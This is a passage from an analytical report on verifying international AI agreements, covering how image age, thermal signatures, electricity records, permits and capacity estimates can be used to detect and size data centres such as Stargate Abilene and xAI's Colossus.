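Maps drawn from images can be even more out of date than the images themselves. Janosov needed the outlines of 42 of the largest US data centres and tried to get them automatically from OpenStreetMap, a free map drawn by volunteers. The map showed no buildings at many of the newer sites. When the software selected the nearest or largest building, it often picked a neighbour's. A site missing from the map can therefore be recorded with the wrong company's roof and cooling equipment. Janosov traced all 42 sites by hand, which would be impractical for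 a search that produced 10,000 suspected sites.

Old pictures can also distort tests of detection software, such as Joshua Clymer's classifier. If a test pairs a data centre that opened in 2025 with a picture from 2023, the classifier can correctly report a field and still be marked as missing a data centre. If the tester removes such pairs, the score fairly measures how well the software recognises data centres, but it no longer shows how many the software would find on a real map, where images vary in age. Clymer's classifier missed only four sites, so a single outdated picture among them would change the result noticeably. Any such test should list the capture date of each picture alongside the opening date of each building.

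### Estimating the missing share

A simple formula shows how much an old set of images could miss. Suppose the number of data centres doubles at a steady rate. One doubling time ago there were half as many as today, and two doubling times ago a quarter as many. More generally, the share of today's sites that already existed is 2 to the power of minus the image age divided by the doubling time. The remaining sites are absent from the images:

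Missing share = 1 − 2^(−image age ÷ doubling time)

If the number of sites doubles every 12 months, images that are 6, 12 and 18 months old miss about 29%, 50% and 65% of today's sites, respectively. The table shows the percentages for other growth rates.

| Image age | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 24 months | Doubling every 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% | 16% | 8% | 2% |
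| 6 months | 37% | 29% | 16% | 4% |
| 12 months | 60% | 50% | 29% | 8% |
| 18 months | 75% | 65% | 41% | 12% |

These losses add to those caused by the classifier's own mistakes. If 12-month-old images show only half of today's data centres, and the classifier recognises 90% of those, the search will find 45% of today's sites. A better classifier could raise that to 50% at most, while new images could raise it to 90%.

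The formula assumes that growth is steady, that no site closes and that all the images are equally old. The last assumption matters for patchwork maps. If half the images were brand new and half were 24 months old, their average age would be 12 months, but with a 12-month doubling time they would miss 37.5% of sites, not 50%. (This supposes that new sites are spread evenly over both halves. If the mapmaker updates cities first and companies build in the countryside, the result would be worse.)

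The 65% estimate of the missing share also assumes that a site becomes visible only on the day it opens, which is too pessimistic for new buildings. The first part of the Abilene campus took 15 months to build, so an 18-month-old image of a similar site that opened today would be only three months too old to show the start of construction. Subtracting 15 months from the image age reduces the missing share to 16%. This lower figure applies only if analysts treat every large construction site as a possible data centre, and a converted building may show no visible construction before it opens.

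The growth rate depends on which data centres are counted. Janosov found that land clearing began between 2020 and 2025 at 19 of the 42 sites (45%), so images from 2019 would have shown none of those 19 under construction. Growth from 23 sites to 42 over the seven years to 2026 corresponds to a doubling time of about eight years. The true doubling time could be shorter, because some of the other 23 sites may have been built after 2019 on land without vegetation. The sample also consists of large data centres of every kind, many of them older than the AI boom.

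emLab's projection for all US data centres is faster. At 7 a month, companies would have built about 1,340 from 2010 to 2025, and at 65 a month they would have added about 715 in the first 11 months of 2026. Images from a year ago would then miss roughly 35% of the total, or less once data centres from before 2010 are included.

AI computing capacity seems to be growing faster still. If the chips that account for the 15.1 GW in Epoch AI's database average as much computing per watt as Nvidia's B200, and the database covers 46% of the world's capacity, the world total is about 40 million H100-equivalents, up from about 15 million thirteen months earlier. At that rate, capacity doubles roughly every nine months. Uncertainty about the database's coverage alone means the doubling time could be anywhere from 6 to 21 months, and growth would be slower if many of the chips are older.

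A 12-month doubling time probably overstates how fast the number of buildings is growing and may understate how fast computing power is growing. Old images would miss a larger share of the world's chips than of its data centres, partly because new sites tend to be bigger. Some of the newer chips are also inside buildings that the old images do show, where owners have replaced hardware without changing anything outdoors.

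### Converted buildings

An existing building converted into a data centre is harder to notice than a new building because the old and new images show the same roof in the same place. Colossus occupies a former appliance factory, and Helios in Texas used to be a cryptocurrency mine. Labels made before these conversions would have been correct at the time.

This situation may be fairly common. By 2018, 17 of Janosov's 42 sites were mainly on land that already had buildings or paving, and such land made up about 26% of the total area. Some of these sites were already data centres by then, so we can't tell from these figures how many owners converted a building. But a search for newly cleared fields would miss many places where a data centre might be.

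An analyst has to compare the equipment around a building, instead of its outline, to detect a conversion to an AI data centre. New rows of chillers, generators or transformers beside an old warehouse would be a good reason to relabel it. A converted cryptocurrency mine is harder to detect because it already had the cooling and the substation, so even a recent image might not show that its owner had switched to AI chips.

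Acting on an old label had far worse consequences in a military case. On 28 February 2026, a missile strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, around 120 of them children, according to Iranian officials. The school building had once been part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Human Rights Watch established from satellite images that a wall was built between them between February and September 2016, and a commercial image from nine days before the strike shows the school separated from the compound. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces were responsible and that their failure to update and verify their intelligence was reckless. The mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence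 placing a senior commander at the site, so old data may not be the whole explanation. The Pentagon had published no findings by mid-September, but Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* summarises an account from officials familiar with its investigation. They said that a US analyst recorded the changes in 2019 in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and that later reviews of the building did not correct that database. They added that the pace of the campaign, with more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, left less time for checks.

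### Dating a change wrongly

If one picture shows bare ground and the next shows a roof, the roof could have gone up at any time between the two. An analyst who guesses the midpoint will be wrong by at most half the gap, and by a quarter of it on average if every day is equally likely. An analyst who uses the date of the first picture that shows the roof will always be late, sometimes by almost the whole gap.

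At Ajman, the sharp images alone show only that the first groundworks began between 3 May and 16 November 2024, a gap of 197 days. The midpoint, 9 August, could be wrong by more than three months either way. If an agreement had banned new construction from 1 August, those images could not have shown whether Khazna had started before the ban or broken it. The free Sentinel-2 image of 14 October, which already shows the outline of the site, narrows the gap to 164 days. A full series of clear Sentinel-2 images, taken five days apart, could reduce the possible error to two or three days for anything large enough to see at 10 m resolution.

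Yearly composites give much coarser dates. Janosov compared the greenness of each site with that of its surroundings, and recorded a construction break in the first year when the difference fell more than three standard deviations below its 2017–2019 average. Each composite covers the greenest part of the year, so a field cleared just afterwards would not show up until the following year. The break also marks only the beginning of a change. At one Amazon site on former farmland, the break came in 2021, but the vegetation kept declining until 2024. Janosov has not yet checked these years against construction records, so their typical error is unknown.

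A field that is green in June and brown in December may look as if someone had cleared it, even if only the season has changed. This was one objection to the viral pictures of data-centre deforestation that prompted Janosov's study. Comparing images from the same month in different years avoids most of this problem. Subtracting the change in the surrounding land, as Janosov did, also removes the effect of a drought.

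When checking an agreement, an honest answer is a date range, such as "after 3 May and before 14 October 2024", rather than "October 2024". A range is less satisfying, but it lets the other side see exactly which extra image would settle the matter.

### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to record when the satellite took each picture. For a composite, the record should include the dates of the first and last passes used. For a map with labels, like the one from Memphis, it should include separate dates for the picture and the labels. It should also give the date when someone last confirmed what each building is for. This takes almost no work for new images, though finding the dates of pictures already in a database could take a lot.

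Dates make it possible to set a maximum image age. Rearranging the formula gives the oldest images a verifier can use for a chosen missing share:

Maximum age = −doubling time × log₂(1 − acceptable missing share)

With a 12-month doubling time, a verifier who is willing to miss 10% of sites needs images no older than about 55 days. For 5%, the limit is about 27 days. These limits apply to a search for unknown sites. For a known site, the limit should depend on how quickly the equipment could change and how serious a mistake would be. One possible set of rules, using SkyFi's minimum price of $750 for a new sharp image, would be:

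| Purpose | Maximum image age | Cost of images |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a region for new construction | 1 month | Free at 10 m resolution |
| Checking a declared site under construction | 1 month | $9,000 per site per year |
| Checking a finished declared site | 3 months | $3,000 per site per year |
| Accusing a state of a violation | A new image, taken after the suspicion arose | $750 |

Sites under construction need frequent images because a whole row of chillers can arrive soon after the last image was taken. Monthly images of all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database would cost $864,000 a year, and quarterly images would cost $288,000. Analysts' salaries would add to these costs, but either sum is small compared with the price of a data centre that costs billions of dollars. Updating the baseline for a dormant site is a separate problem, since its exterior may hardly change for years.

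Over wide areas, free images at 10 m resolution can show where it is worth buying a sharper one. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026) demonstrates a simple version of this method. Its software downloads Sentinel-2 images of a square around a chosen point for two dates a year apart, searching a 30-day window around each date for an image with little cloud. The example covers a square 6 km across at an Amazon site and compares November 2024 with November 2025, which avoids seasonal differences because both images are from the same time of year.

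How late an analyst finds a newly cleared site depends more on how often they run the comparison than on the one-year gap between the images. An analyst who runs it once a year would find a site six months late on average, and running it monthly would cut that to about two weeks, plus any delay from cloud cover. Checking each alarm would require a sharp image costing at least $750, so 100 alarms a month would cost at least $75,000.

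Monitoring vegetation change would miss many conversions of existing buildings. No vegetation change has appeared since 2017 at 23 of Janosov's 42 sites, either because the data centre was already there or because the land was already bare. Verifiers would need to buy some high-resolution images on a fixed schedule, rather than waiting for a detected change. Large warehouses and factories with high-capacity power connections would be the obvious places to start.

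Radar satellites can image a site when cloud hides it from optical ones. Under the draft treaty, a state would have five days to clarify a formal concern. Even if an optical satellite passed every day, a 70% chance of cloud on each pass would leave a 17% chance of no clear picture in those five days. At $3,250, a sharp radar scene costs more than four times the minimum price of an optical image, so it makes sense to order one only when cloud has hidden a site for too long. A radar image should show that a new hall has gone up. It is less certain that an analyst could use one to count chillers or tell them from generators.

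States could also exchange baselines when an agreement begins. Each state would provide a dated, sharp image of every site it declares and a list of the outdoor equipment there, and the others would check these against their own images taken in the same few weeks. Later disputes would then be about changes since a known date. One image of each of Epoch AI's 96 sites would cost $72,000. A sharp baseline of the entire United States, at $12 per km², would cost almost $120 million, so states would have to use 10 m images for the rest of the country.

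An agreed baseline can be wrong from the start. If a state had already hidden chips in a factory, the baseline would record the building as a factory, and every later comparison would correctly show no change. The exchange ought to cover some undeclared buildings with large power supplies, and inspectors should be able to reopen accepted entries. Corrections also have to reach every copy of the record. By the officials' account, a newer image would not have helped at Minab while the analyst's note remained in a separate system.

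Analysts need to be allowed to answer "unknown". If the newest clear image of a valley is 14 months old and shows no data centre, an analyst can conclude only that none was visible then. Under pressure to answer yes or no, the analyst may record "no data centre", and the next person to read the database will not know how old the evidence was.

The drawbacks of this remedy are political. A government could call any gap in the images suspicious, and a cheat might choose to build where the sky is usually cloudy. A time limit on "unknown" findings would reduce both problems. For example, a finding of "unknown" that lasted 60 days could automatically trigger a radar image and, if that did not settle the matter, a request for a visit.

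## Heat, steam and fan motion as signs of operation

Even an up-to-date image may not show whether a finished data centre is running, because the building looks much the same either way. But when its cooling equipment is working, the fans turn, the metal warms up and some designs give off steam.

### Signs in ordinary photographs

A spinning fan can leave coloured smears in a satellite photograph. Many imaging satellites record red, green and blue light with separate rows of detectors, which pass over the same spot a fraction of a second apart. The three colours line up if the fan is still, but the blades of a fan turning twice a second move 36 degrees in a twentieth of a second, so they appear in a different position in each colour.

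In the annotated image in Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, many of the cooling fans have these coloured artefacts, and there are cars at the building entrances. Epoch AI considers this strong evidence that Buildings 1 and 2 are operational. The artefacts are good evidence that the cooling was on. Wind can turn a fan that is off, but it is unlikely to explain movement across many fans at once. It is less clear that chips were computing, because engineers also run the fans when they test a new site, often with load banks, which are large electric heaters that stand in for the servers. The engineers would probably park at the same entrances, so the cars could be there in either case.

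Steam can show that a cooling tower is running. When moist air leaves the tower and mixes with cooler air, some of the water vapour condenses into a visible plume, as *Wind tunnel experiment for visible plume from mechanical draft cooling tower* explains. Epoch AI used this sign to conclude that two buildings at Google's Lancaster site were already running before the date of its annotated image (*Google Lancaster*). Steam is slightly better evidence than fan motion because the tower needs warm water to produce it, but a test with load banks can also provide warm water.

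A lack of visible steam is weak evidence that a site is idle. Air-cooled chillers never produce it, and the plume from a busy cooling tower may evaporate almost at once in warm, dry air, so the same tower could have a tall plume at dawn and none by midday.

Neither sign shows how much computing a site does. Epoch AI estimates that Eagle Mountain and Lancaster have almost the same IT power, at 133 MW and 137 MW, but that Eagle Mountain has 151,000 H100-equivalents and Lancaster only 87,000.

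### What a thermal camera measures

The total infrared radiation that a surface emits depends on the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins, a scale that starts at absolute zero and on which 300 K is about 27 °C:

Radiated power = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × area × temperature⁴

The result is in watts if the area is in square metres. Emissivity is a number between 0 and 1 that compares the surface with a perfect emitter. Most painted surfaces and roofing materials are above 0.9, while shiny bare metal can be below 0.1 and look much colder in a thermal image than it is.

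A 50,000 m² roof with an emissivity of 0.95 radiates about 21.8 MW at 300 K and about 23.3 MW at 305 K. Warming the whole roof by 5 K therefore adds roughly 1.5 MW, only 1.5% of the heat from a 100 MW site.

Heat from the hall would probably warm the roof by less than 5 K. A roof 5 K warmer would radiate about 30 W more per square metre, and all of that heat would have to pass through the roof from inside. If the hall were 15 K warmer than the outside air, a well-insulated roof might let through only about 3 W per square metre. The owner could halve that by doubling the insulation while keeping all the chips running.

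The sun has a much larger effect. Full sunlight delivers about 1,000 W per square metre, so a white roof of 50,000 m² that reflects 70% of it still absorbs 15 MW. If dirt reduced that to 65%, the roof would absorb another 2.5 MW, which is more than the extra radiation in the example.

Most of a data centre's heat leaves in moving air or water vapour. For an air-cooled site:

Heat removed per second = mass of air per second × specific heat of air × temperature rise

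Removing 100 MW of heat with air that warms by 10 K takes about 10 tonnes of air a second. With 20 tonnes a second, the air would warm by only 5 K, although the site would be using just as much power. Evaporation also removes heat without making the air hotter. A tower that removed all 100 MW this way would use about 41 litres of water a second.

The warm air is hard to image because it emits little at the wavelengths that thermal cameras usually record, so the camera mainly measures the temperature of the fans, coils and casings that the air has warmed. These surfaces are still much more useful than the roof, because the site's heat passes through them.

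Small temperature differences are easier to detect than the roof example may suggest. HotSat-2, SatVu's current thermal satellite, has mid-wave infrared sensors, according to Solicitors Journal's *Fieldfisher guides SatVu on satellite launch*. Warming a surface from 300 to 305 K increases its total radiation by 7%, but increases its radiation at 4 micrometres, a mid-wave wavelength, by about 22%. However, sunlight also contains mid-wave infrared, so daytime images include some reflected light.

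Resolution determines which equipment an analyst can examine. *HeatMat* (2026), a study of urban heat, notes that the Landsat satellite maps surface temperature with 100 m pixels every 16 days. The example roof would cover about five of these pixels. The company Hydrosat (2026) advertises 30 m data with an error of less than 2 K. A 30 m² chiller 20 K warmer than its surroundings would raise the average temperature of a 30 m pixel by only 0.7 K, well within that error. The same chiller would fill two or three of HotSat-2's 3.5 m pixels.

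### SatVu's pictures

SatVu's best-known image of a data centre, released on 16 December 2025, shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. According to SatVu's announcement, distinct heat signatures across the chillers, transformers and electrical yards make clear which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. The announcement gives no temperatures or power readings, and no explanation of how SatVu confirmed that the cooler parts were dormant.

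The announcement also describes the activity as "near-real-time", which is doubtful. SatVu's first satellite worked for only six months in 2023, according to The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026), and the second had not yet launched. If the picture came from SatVu's own satellite, it was about two years old when the company released it.

SatVu sells these images, and its sales material overstates what they can show. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises investors proof of when a site goes live, often days or weeks before any announcement. It also promises monitoring that works "24/7, regardless of weather", but clouds block thermal infrared. The headline about seeing inside buildings is misleading too, because a thermal camera records outer surfaces, and indoor activity appears only if it warms them.

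SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reports that HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, began commercial operations on 29 June. According to SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns*, the satellite detected activity at a Cuban oil refinery two days before the authorities announced it. This is a useful demonstration, but a refinery's flares and furnaces are far hotter than a data centre's chillers.

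SatVu plans eight satellites and, in March, expected to launch the next one this year. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* that a future constellation could image a site up to 20 times a day. HotSat-2 alone has at most one chance a day to image a site.

### Thermal surveys from aircraft and drones

Aircraft and drones have produced better-documented thermal evidence than satellites, mostly about gas turbines. After photographs showed 35 turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned a thermal flight in April 2025. Thermal imaging showed 33 of them giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*.

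A hot turbine may be producing much less than its full output. All 35 turbines together could generate 422 MW, so 33 of average size would produce about 398 MW at full power. That is well above the 300 MW published for the entire data centre, which was also drawing power from the grid, so at least some of the turbines were probably running at part load.

Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes a similar survey at Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had put 27 turbines to power Colossus 2. Drone images from late January 2026, reviewed by several experts, showed 15 turbines running without permits. Public records obtained by Floodlight showed that xAI had used at least 18 since November, but some of those could have run only on other days. Mississippi's regulator disputed the need for permits but referred to turbines "currently operating" at the site, so there was little doubt that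 the survey had correctly found turbines in use.

Turbine activity also may not show how much of the neighbouring data centre is running. In a drone survey of the Stargate campus in Abilene, SynMax found warm heat exchangers along both of the first two buildings, each with a capacity of 120 MW, but exhaust from only one of the ten gas units (SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research*). An analyst who looked only at the gas units might have concluded that the campus was barely running.

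SynMax interprets warm heat exchangers as active computing and cold ones as idle or offline. Its images show only that both buildings were removing heat, though SynMax calls them definitive evidence of live AI work on Nvidia's chips. AI work is the likeliest explanation because the owner had already announced that the site was operational, but load banks would have warmed the same equipment. SynMax reports no meter readings, and its survey included no finished building known to be idle, so it could not show how often the method gives a wrong answer.

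### Other explanations for each sign

The grades below apply to one clear observation of a site that an analyst already believes is a data centre. They are judgements, because nobody has published error rates for these signs.

| Sign | What it shows most directly | What else could cause it | Strength as evidence of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam from cooling towers | Warm water is evaporating | Tests with load banks, or cooling for other equipment | Moderate to strong |
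| Warm chillers at night | Heat is leaving the building | Tests with load banks | Moderate to strong |
| Motion on many fans | Air is moving through the cooling equipment | Tests, or occasionally wind | Moderate |
| Hot turbine exhaust | A turbine is burning fuel | Tests, or power for another user | Moderate |
| Warm transformers | The substation is connected | Sunlight, another customer, or a connection with little load | Weak to moderate |
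| Parked cars | People are on the site | Builders, installers or guards | Weak |

Transformers rank low as signs of operation because they give off some heat whenever they are connected, even if no chips are running. The rest of their heat rises with the square of the current, so at half load it falls to a quarter of its full-load level. A warm substation may therefore be supplying a data hall at any load, from almost idle to full.

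Testing can explain most of these signs, so seeing several on the same day adds less confidence than it seems to. Repeated observations are more useful because tests end. Chillers that are still warm on clear nights three months later are much more likely to be serving computers.

### Converting heat into megawatts

No published study appears to have compared thermal images of an AI data centre with its metered electricity use. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report lists thermal imaging of working data centres as a subject for future research. Without such a comparison, nobody can put a reliable margin of error on a power estimate based on a thermal image.

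The closest research concerns power stations and suspected weapons plants. Savannah River National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed a computer model that uses a thermal image of a cooling tower to estimate how much heat the tower is removing. *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)* (Aleman and Garrett, 2015) describes the method. The model starts with an assumed temperature for the water entering the tower, calculates how warm the exhaust should then be, and adjusts the assumed temperature until the result matches the image. It uses the final water temperature to calculate the heat removed.

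The laboratory checked the model against measurements from its own towers in 2004 and 2005, so calibration is possible in principle. But the user has to know or estimate the weather and the water flow. When the fans are on, the user also needs the airflow, which a satellite image does not show. An error in the assumed airflow causes a proportional error in the result, so if a dry cooler moved half as much air as the analyst assumed, the calculated heat would be twice the true value.

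Aleman and Garrett also report that towers at suspected weapons sites often run for long periods with their fans off and warm water still circulating. Natural draught and wind move the air instead. Stationary fans on these towers therefore don't show that the site is idle.

Even measuring the temperature of a cooling tower's exhaust is difficult. A camera's reading mixes radiation from the fan, the casing around it and the space below, and the atmosphere alters the signal on its way up. Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues (2009), in *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers*, found that the apparent temperature had to be corrected by about 1 to 9 K to get the real one. In a dry cooler that warms the air by 10 K, a remaining error of 3 K would change the power estimate by 30%.

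The laboratory also tried to estimate heat from the size of a steam plume in ordinary photographs. SciencePod's *Assessment of mechanical draft cooling tower thermal emissions from visual images*, a summary of the 2023 study, gives an average error of 6 to 12% against the observed power output, averaged over time. That would be a smaller error than the factor of 1.4 for Epoch AI's counts of cooling equipment. But in a follow-up, Sobecki, Deschaine and d’Entremont (2024) acknowledge that the model could not accurately predict individual cases, so they added a neural network to improve it. A long series of images may therefore give a fair average for one well-studied tower, but an estimate from a single picture is likely to have a larger error.

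*Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* describes six field studies at a nuclear power station. They found that a model could simulate a cooling tower's plume well if the plume was large enough and the weather was known and steady. The simulation was less accurate for small plumes and in gusty wind. The studies covered two large towers, whereas a data centre's steam usually comes from many small ones.

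Heat is easier to measure when it leaves through a surface the camera can see. *Direct measurement of heat flux from cooling lake thermal imagery* (Garrett, Villa-Aleman and colleagues) reports laboratory tests in which the heat leaving a water surface was directly related to how much the temperature varied across it, for total flows of 400 to 1,800 W per square metre. This is relevant to detecting data centres that pump their heat into a large body of water, an evasion method described in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. The heat could be conspicuous in a small pond, but 100 MW spread over 10 km² of lake would add only 10 W per square metre.

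Intelligence agencies may have better calibrations than the public. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency paid for the Savannah River work, and The National reports that the United States is thought to have powerful thermal satellites whose images it shares only with its closest intelligence allies. Other parties to an AI agreement could not check a power estimate based on secret data.

### Whether a working site stays at a steady temperature

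In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest that working data centres may stay within a narrow temperature range throughout the day because the chips run constantly and the cooling keeps removing their heat. A test based on this wouldn't require converting heat into megawatts. They rate infrared satellites as highly feasible within a year, but have low confidence in most of their feasibility ratings. They did not test the idea on a real site.

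It seems unlikely to work in this simple form. A constant load keeps the cooling equipment warmer than the outside air by a roughly constant amount, so the equipment's temperature still changes with the weather. Suppose the outside air is 15 °C before dawn and 35 °C in the afternoon, and a steady load warms the cooling air by 10 degrees. The exhaust then ranges from 25 to 45 °C, which is the same 20-degree swing as the outside air. The roof's temperature may vary even more because the sun heats it. The air inside the hall probably stays within a narrow range, but a satellite can't measure it.

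A steady surface temperature could also have nothing to do with computing, since reservoirs and thick concrete structures change temperature slowly. AI data centres also do not run at a constant load. Epoch AI estimates that their average power use is 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

A better test would compare the chillers with the backup generators, which are also metal boxes, stand close by and seldom run. If the chillers were several degrees warmer than the generators on most clear nights, the site would almost certainly be removing heat. The comparison would also cancel out part of the effect of the weather, which warms or cools both.

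The best time for thermal imaging is shortly before dawn, when surfaces have had all night to lose the sun's heat and there is no reflected sunlight. By mid-afternoon, an unused generator may be as warm as a working chiller. Wind and rain cool exposed metal at any hour and can shrink the temperature difference between running and idle equipment.

Clouds can make a busy site look less active than it is. Alfouly (2026), in *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature*, explains that their droplets and ice crystals absorb radiation from the ground and emit their own at the lower temperature of the cloud top. Thick cloud is obvious, but thin, high cloud can lower the readings slightly without hiding the site. A cloud's shadow also cools the ground. An analyst should therefore discard doubtful images instead of counting them as evidence of inactivity.

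Following a site through a whole day would require many more images than HotSat-2 can supply. Even with enough satellites, taking an image every six hours for a week would require 28 scenes, costing about €32,000 at UP42's lowest tasking price. The comparison with the generators could start with one clear night image.

### Partial load and bitcoin mines

A site running at half power can look much like one at full power. Some control systems switch off unneeded chillers, which leaves a visible mixture of warm and cool units. Others keep every unit running and slow the fans, which can hold the coolant at almost the same temperature over a wide range of loads. The evenly warm row of heat exchangers that SynMax found at Abilene could therefore have meant either half or full load.

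Counting warm units can also mislead an analyst because owners install spares. If a site has 20 chillers and needs only 16 at full power, it could be running at full power with four cool, rather than at 80%. The number needed also changes with the weather, and on a cold night 10 chillers might remove the same heat as those 16. Thermal images are therefore better for detecting a large change at one site, such as a new row of chillers starting up, than for measuring its load on a particular day.

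Bitcoin mines are harder to rule out, because a chip that uses 1 kW produces 1 kW of heat whether it is training an AI model or mining bitcoin. The clearest example is the Rockdale picture, which SatVu uses to advertise thermal monitoring of data centres, including those for AI. The site belongs to a bitcoin-mining company, and nothing in the reported heat pattern shows what its chips are doing.

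Changes over time might help distinguish a cryptocurrency mine from an AI data centre. A miner can easily stop for an hour when electricity is expensive, while the owner of a long training run would be more reluctant to interrupt it. But an analyst would need frequent images to notice such pauses, and someone hiding an AI project could imitate the pauses. If a mine switched to AI chips, as Helios in Texas did, a series of thermal images might show the chillers cooling down while workers replaced the hardware, then warming up again much as before.

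## Electricity records, chip counts and inspections as cross-checks

An ordinary electricity meter can measure how many megawatts a data centre is using, which no satellite can yet do reliably. Other sources on the ground can show what a builder plans to install, how many chips exist and what is in the racks. Most of this information is available only if somebody hands it over.

| Source | What it adds to an image | Cooperation needed | Main failure |
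|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity records | The load over time | The utility, or a government that can compel it | They miss power generated on site and don't show its purpose |
| Permits | Equipment that nobody has installed yet | A public filing system | Plans change |
| Chip sales and ownership data | A rough limit on how much computing could be missing | Chipmakers and their customers | Smuggling, and an owner's name does not give a location |
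| Inspections | The number and type of chips inside | The host government | Inspectors have to know where to go |

### Electricity records

An office building's electricity load rises in the morning and falls at night, while a data centre's changes much less. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore suggest searching utility records for loads that are high, continuous and flat. Annual totals would not be enough to identify these loads, because a 10 MW load running around the clock uses 87,600 MWh a year, the same as a 30 MW factory running eight hours a day.

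Meter readings are most useful at a declared site. If an owner declares 20 MW of IT power and the peak PUE is 1.4, the site should never draw more than 28 MW. A reading of 45 MW would mean the declaration is wrong or the meter also serves somebody else. A reading of 15 MW would prove much less, since the owner may not be using all the chips.

Finding an undeclared site this way is much harder, because a flat 10 MW load could have many causes. The 137 US bitcoin mines that Koopmanschap and Barten cite have a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously, as do large hospitals and university campuses. At 1 MW, the possible causes also include hotels, cold stores and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration.

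A verifier could clear some of these without a visit. Baker and colleagues point out that anyone can check the output of cryptocurrency mining quickly and with near-certainty. A verifier could ask the owner of a suspected mine to prove its output, and compare it with the site's electricity use. If the owner were also running AI chips there, the mining output would be lower than the electricity use implied, though the verifier would need to know how efficient the mining machines were.

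Power generated on site never passes through the utility's meter. At Abilene, Cleanview found 360 MW of gas turbines in permit documents, in addition to the grid connection. Large sites need dozens of turbines, which are easy to photograph, as xAI's were in Memphis. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore seem too pessimistic when they conclude that generating power off the grid makes concealment relatively easy at any scale. Their conclusion is more convincing at 10 MW, where one or two turbines might be enough. A state-owned utility could also hand over false records.

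### Permits as evidence of capacity

Permits can reveal a data centre before there is anything to see in satellite images. In the United States, builders normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. If a permit lists 40 generators of 3 MW, the owner has planned 120 MW of backup power. Epoch AI notes that owners often size the backup to cover a site's peak demand, so 120 MW would be a fair first estimate of that demand. The estimate could be far too low for the largest new sites, which often have backup for much less than their peak demand.

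Applications may also include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. But local governments differ in what they publish, and a secretive state might publish nothing.

Dates in permits and other filings also need interpretation. For the Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Epoch AI assumes that buildings become operational six months after the completion dates in Texas state filings. At Abilene, it used the filing's date for the second building unchanged because satellite images were consistent with it. Both choices are reasonable, but applying the wrong one could put an analyst's estimate off by six months.

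### The estimates for Abilene

Epoch AI has six sources for the power capacity of the eight buildings on the Abilene campus. Some are direct reports, and others are based on Epoch AI's cooling and chip models. The sources put each building's total facility power between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. The range for the whole campus is 1,112 to 1,520 MW, a difference of about 400 MW, which is more than the published capacity of xAI's first Colossus site.

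Six estimates that fall in a fairly narrow range are more reassuring if they come from independent sources. If each had a typical error of 20% and the errors were independent, their average would have a typical error of about 8%. If the six were copies of two independent figures, three of each, the average would have a typical error of about 14%.

The table shows some of the evidence about the campus, mostly from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Epoch AI attributes the figure of 50,000 chips per building to Crusoe, the campus's developer.

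| Evidence | Power per building | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe's stated capacity | 103 MW of IT power | Crusoe |
| 50,000 chips × 1.2 kW × 1.74 | 104 MW of IT power | Crusoe's chip count and Nvidia's specifications |
| 618 MW for six buildings | 103 MW of IT power | Oracle, which owns the chips |
| Substations of 200 MW and 1 GW, shared by eight buildings | 150 MW in total | Equipment on the site |

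The first two rows agree almost perfectly, but Crusoe supplied both the power figure and the chip count, and may well have calculated one from the other. If Crusoe had exaggerated the size of the project, both figures would be too high and would still agree.

Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, exactly six times Crusoe's design figure of 103 MW per building. Separate measurements of six buildings would be unlikely to add up to exactly that total, so Oracle was probably repeating the design figure. Its statement is useful evidence that the buildings were ready, but it adds little to what Crusoe had already said about their power.

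The substations are better evidence because a company exaggerating to impress investors would have little reason to buy transformers it didn't need. They are not fully independent evidence, though, since their engineers presumably worked from Crusoe's plans. Gas turbines are harder to interpret because the power per building depends on how many buildings they serve. The 360 MW at Abilene would be 180 MW per building if it served only the first two, and 45 MW if it served all eight.

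Epoch AI's count of the chillers depends least on what Crusoe or Oracle said, but the power estimate it gives is imprecise. The estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, so a building that needed 147 MW could be estimated to need anywhere from 105 to 206 MW. Counting chillers can therefore rule out a gross exaggeration, but cannot show whether 139 or 190 MW is closer to the truth.

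Independent sources can also miss the same thing. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in a satellite image from 24 March 2026, and the completion date that a state filing gave for Building 4 had already passed. Epoch AI expected the campus to reach about 600 MW of total facility power on 1 April. Three weeks later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which Epoch AI took to mean IT power, or about 300 MW in total. Epoch AI then moved the 600 MW milestone to late May, according to its *Changelog*. The image and the filing were evidence of construction, but neither could show that the chips were running. Oracle's post was more believable than most company statements because Oracle had no obvious reason to understate the site's capacity. Monthly meter readings would have shown how much power the campus was using.

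### Counting the world's chips

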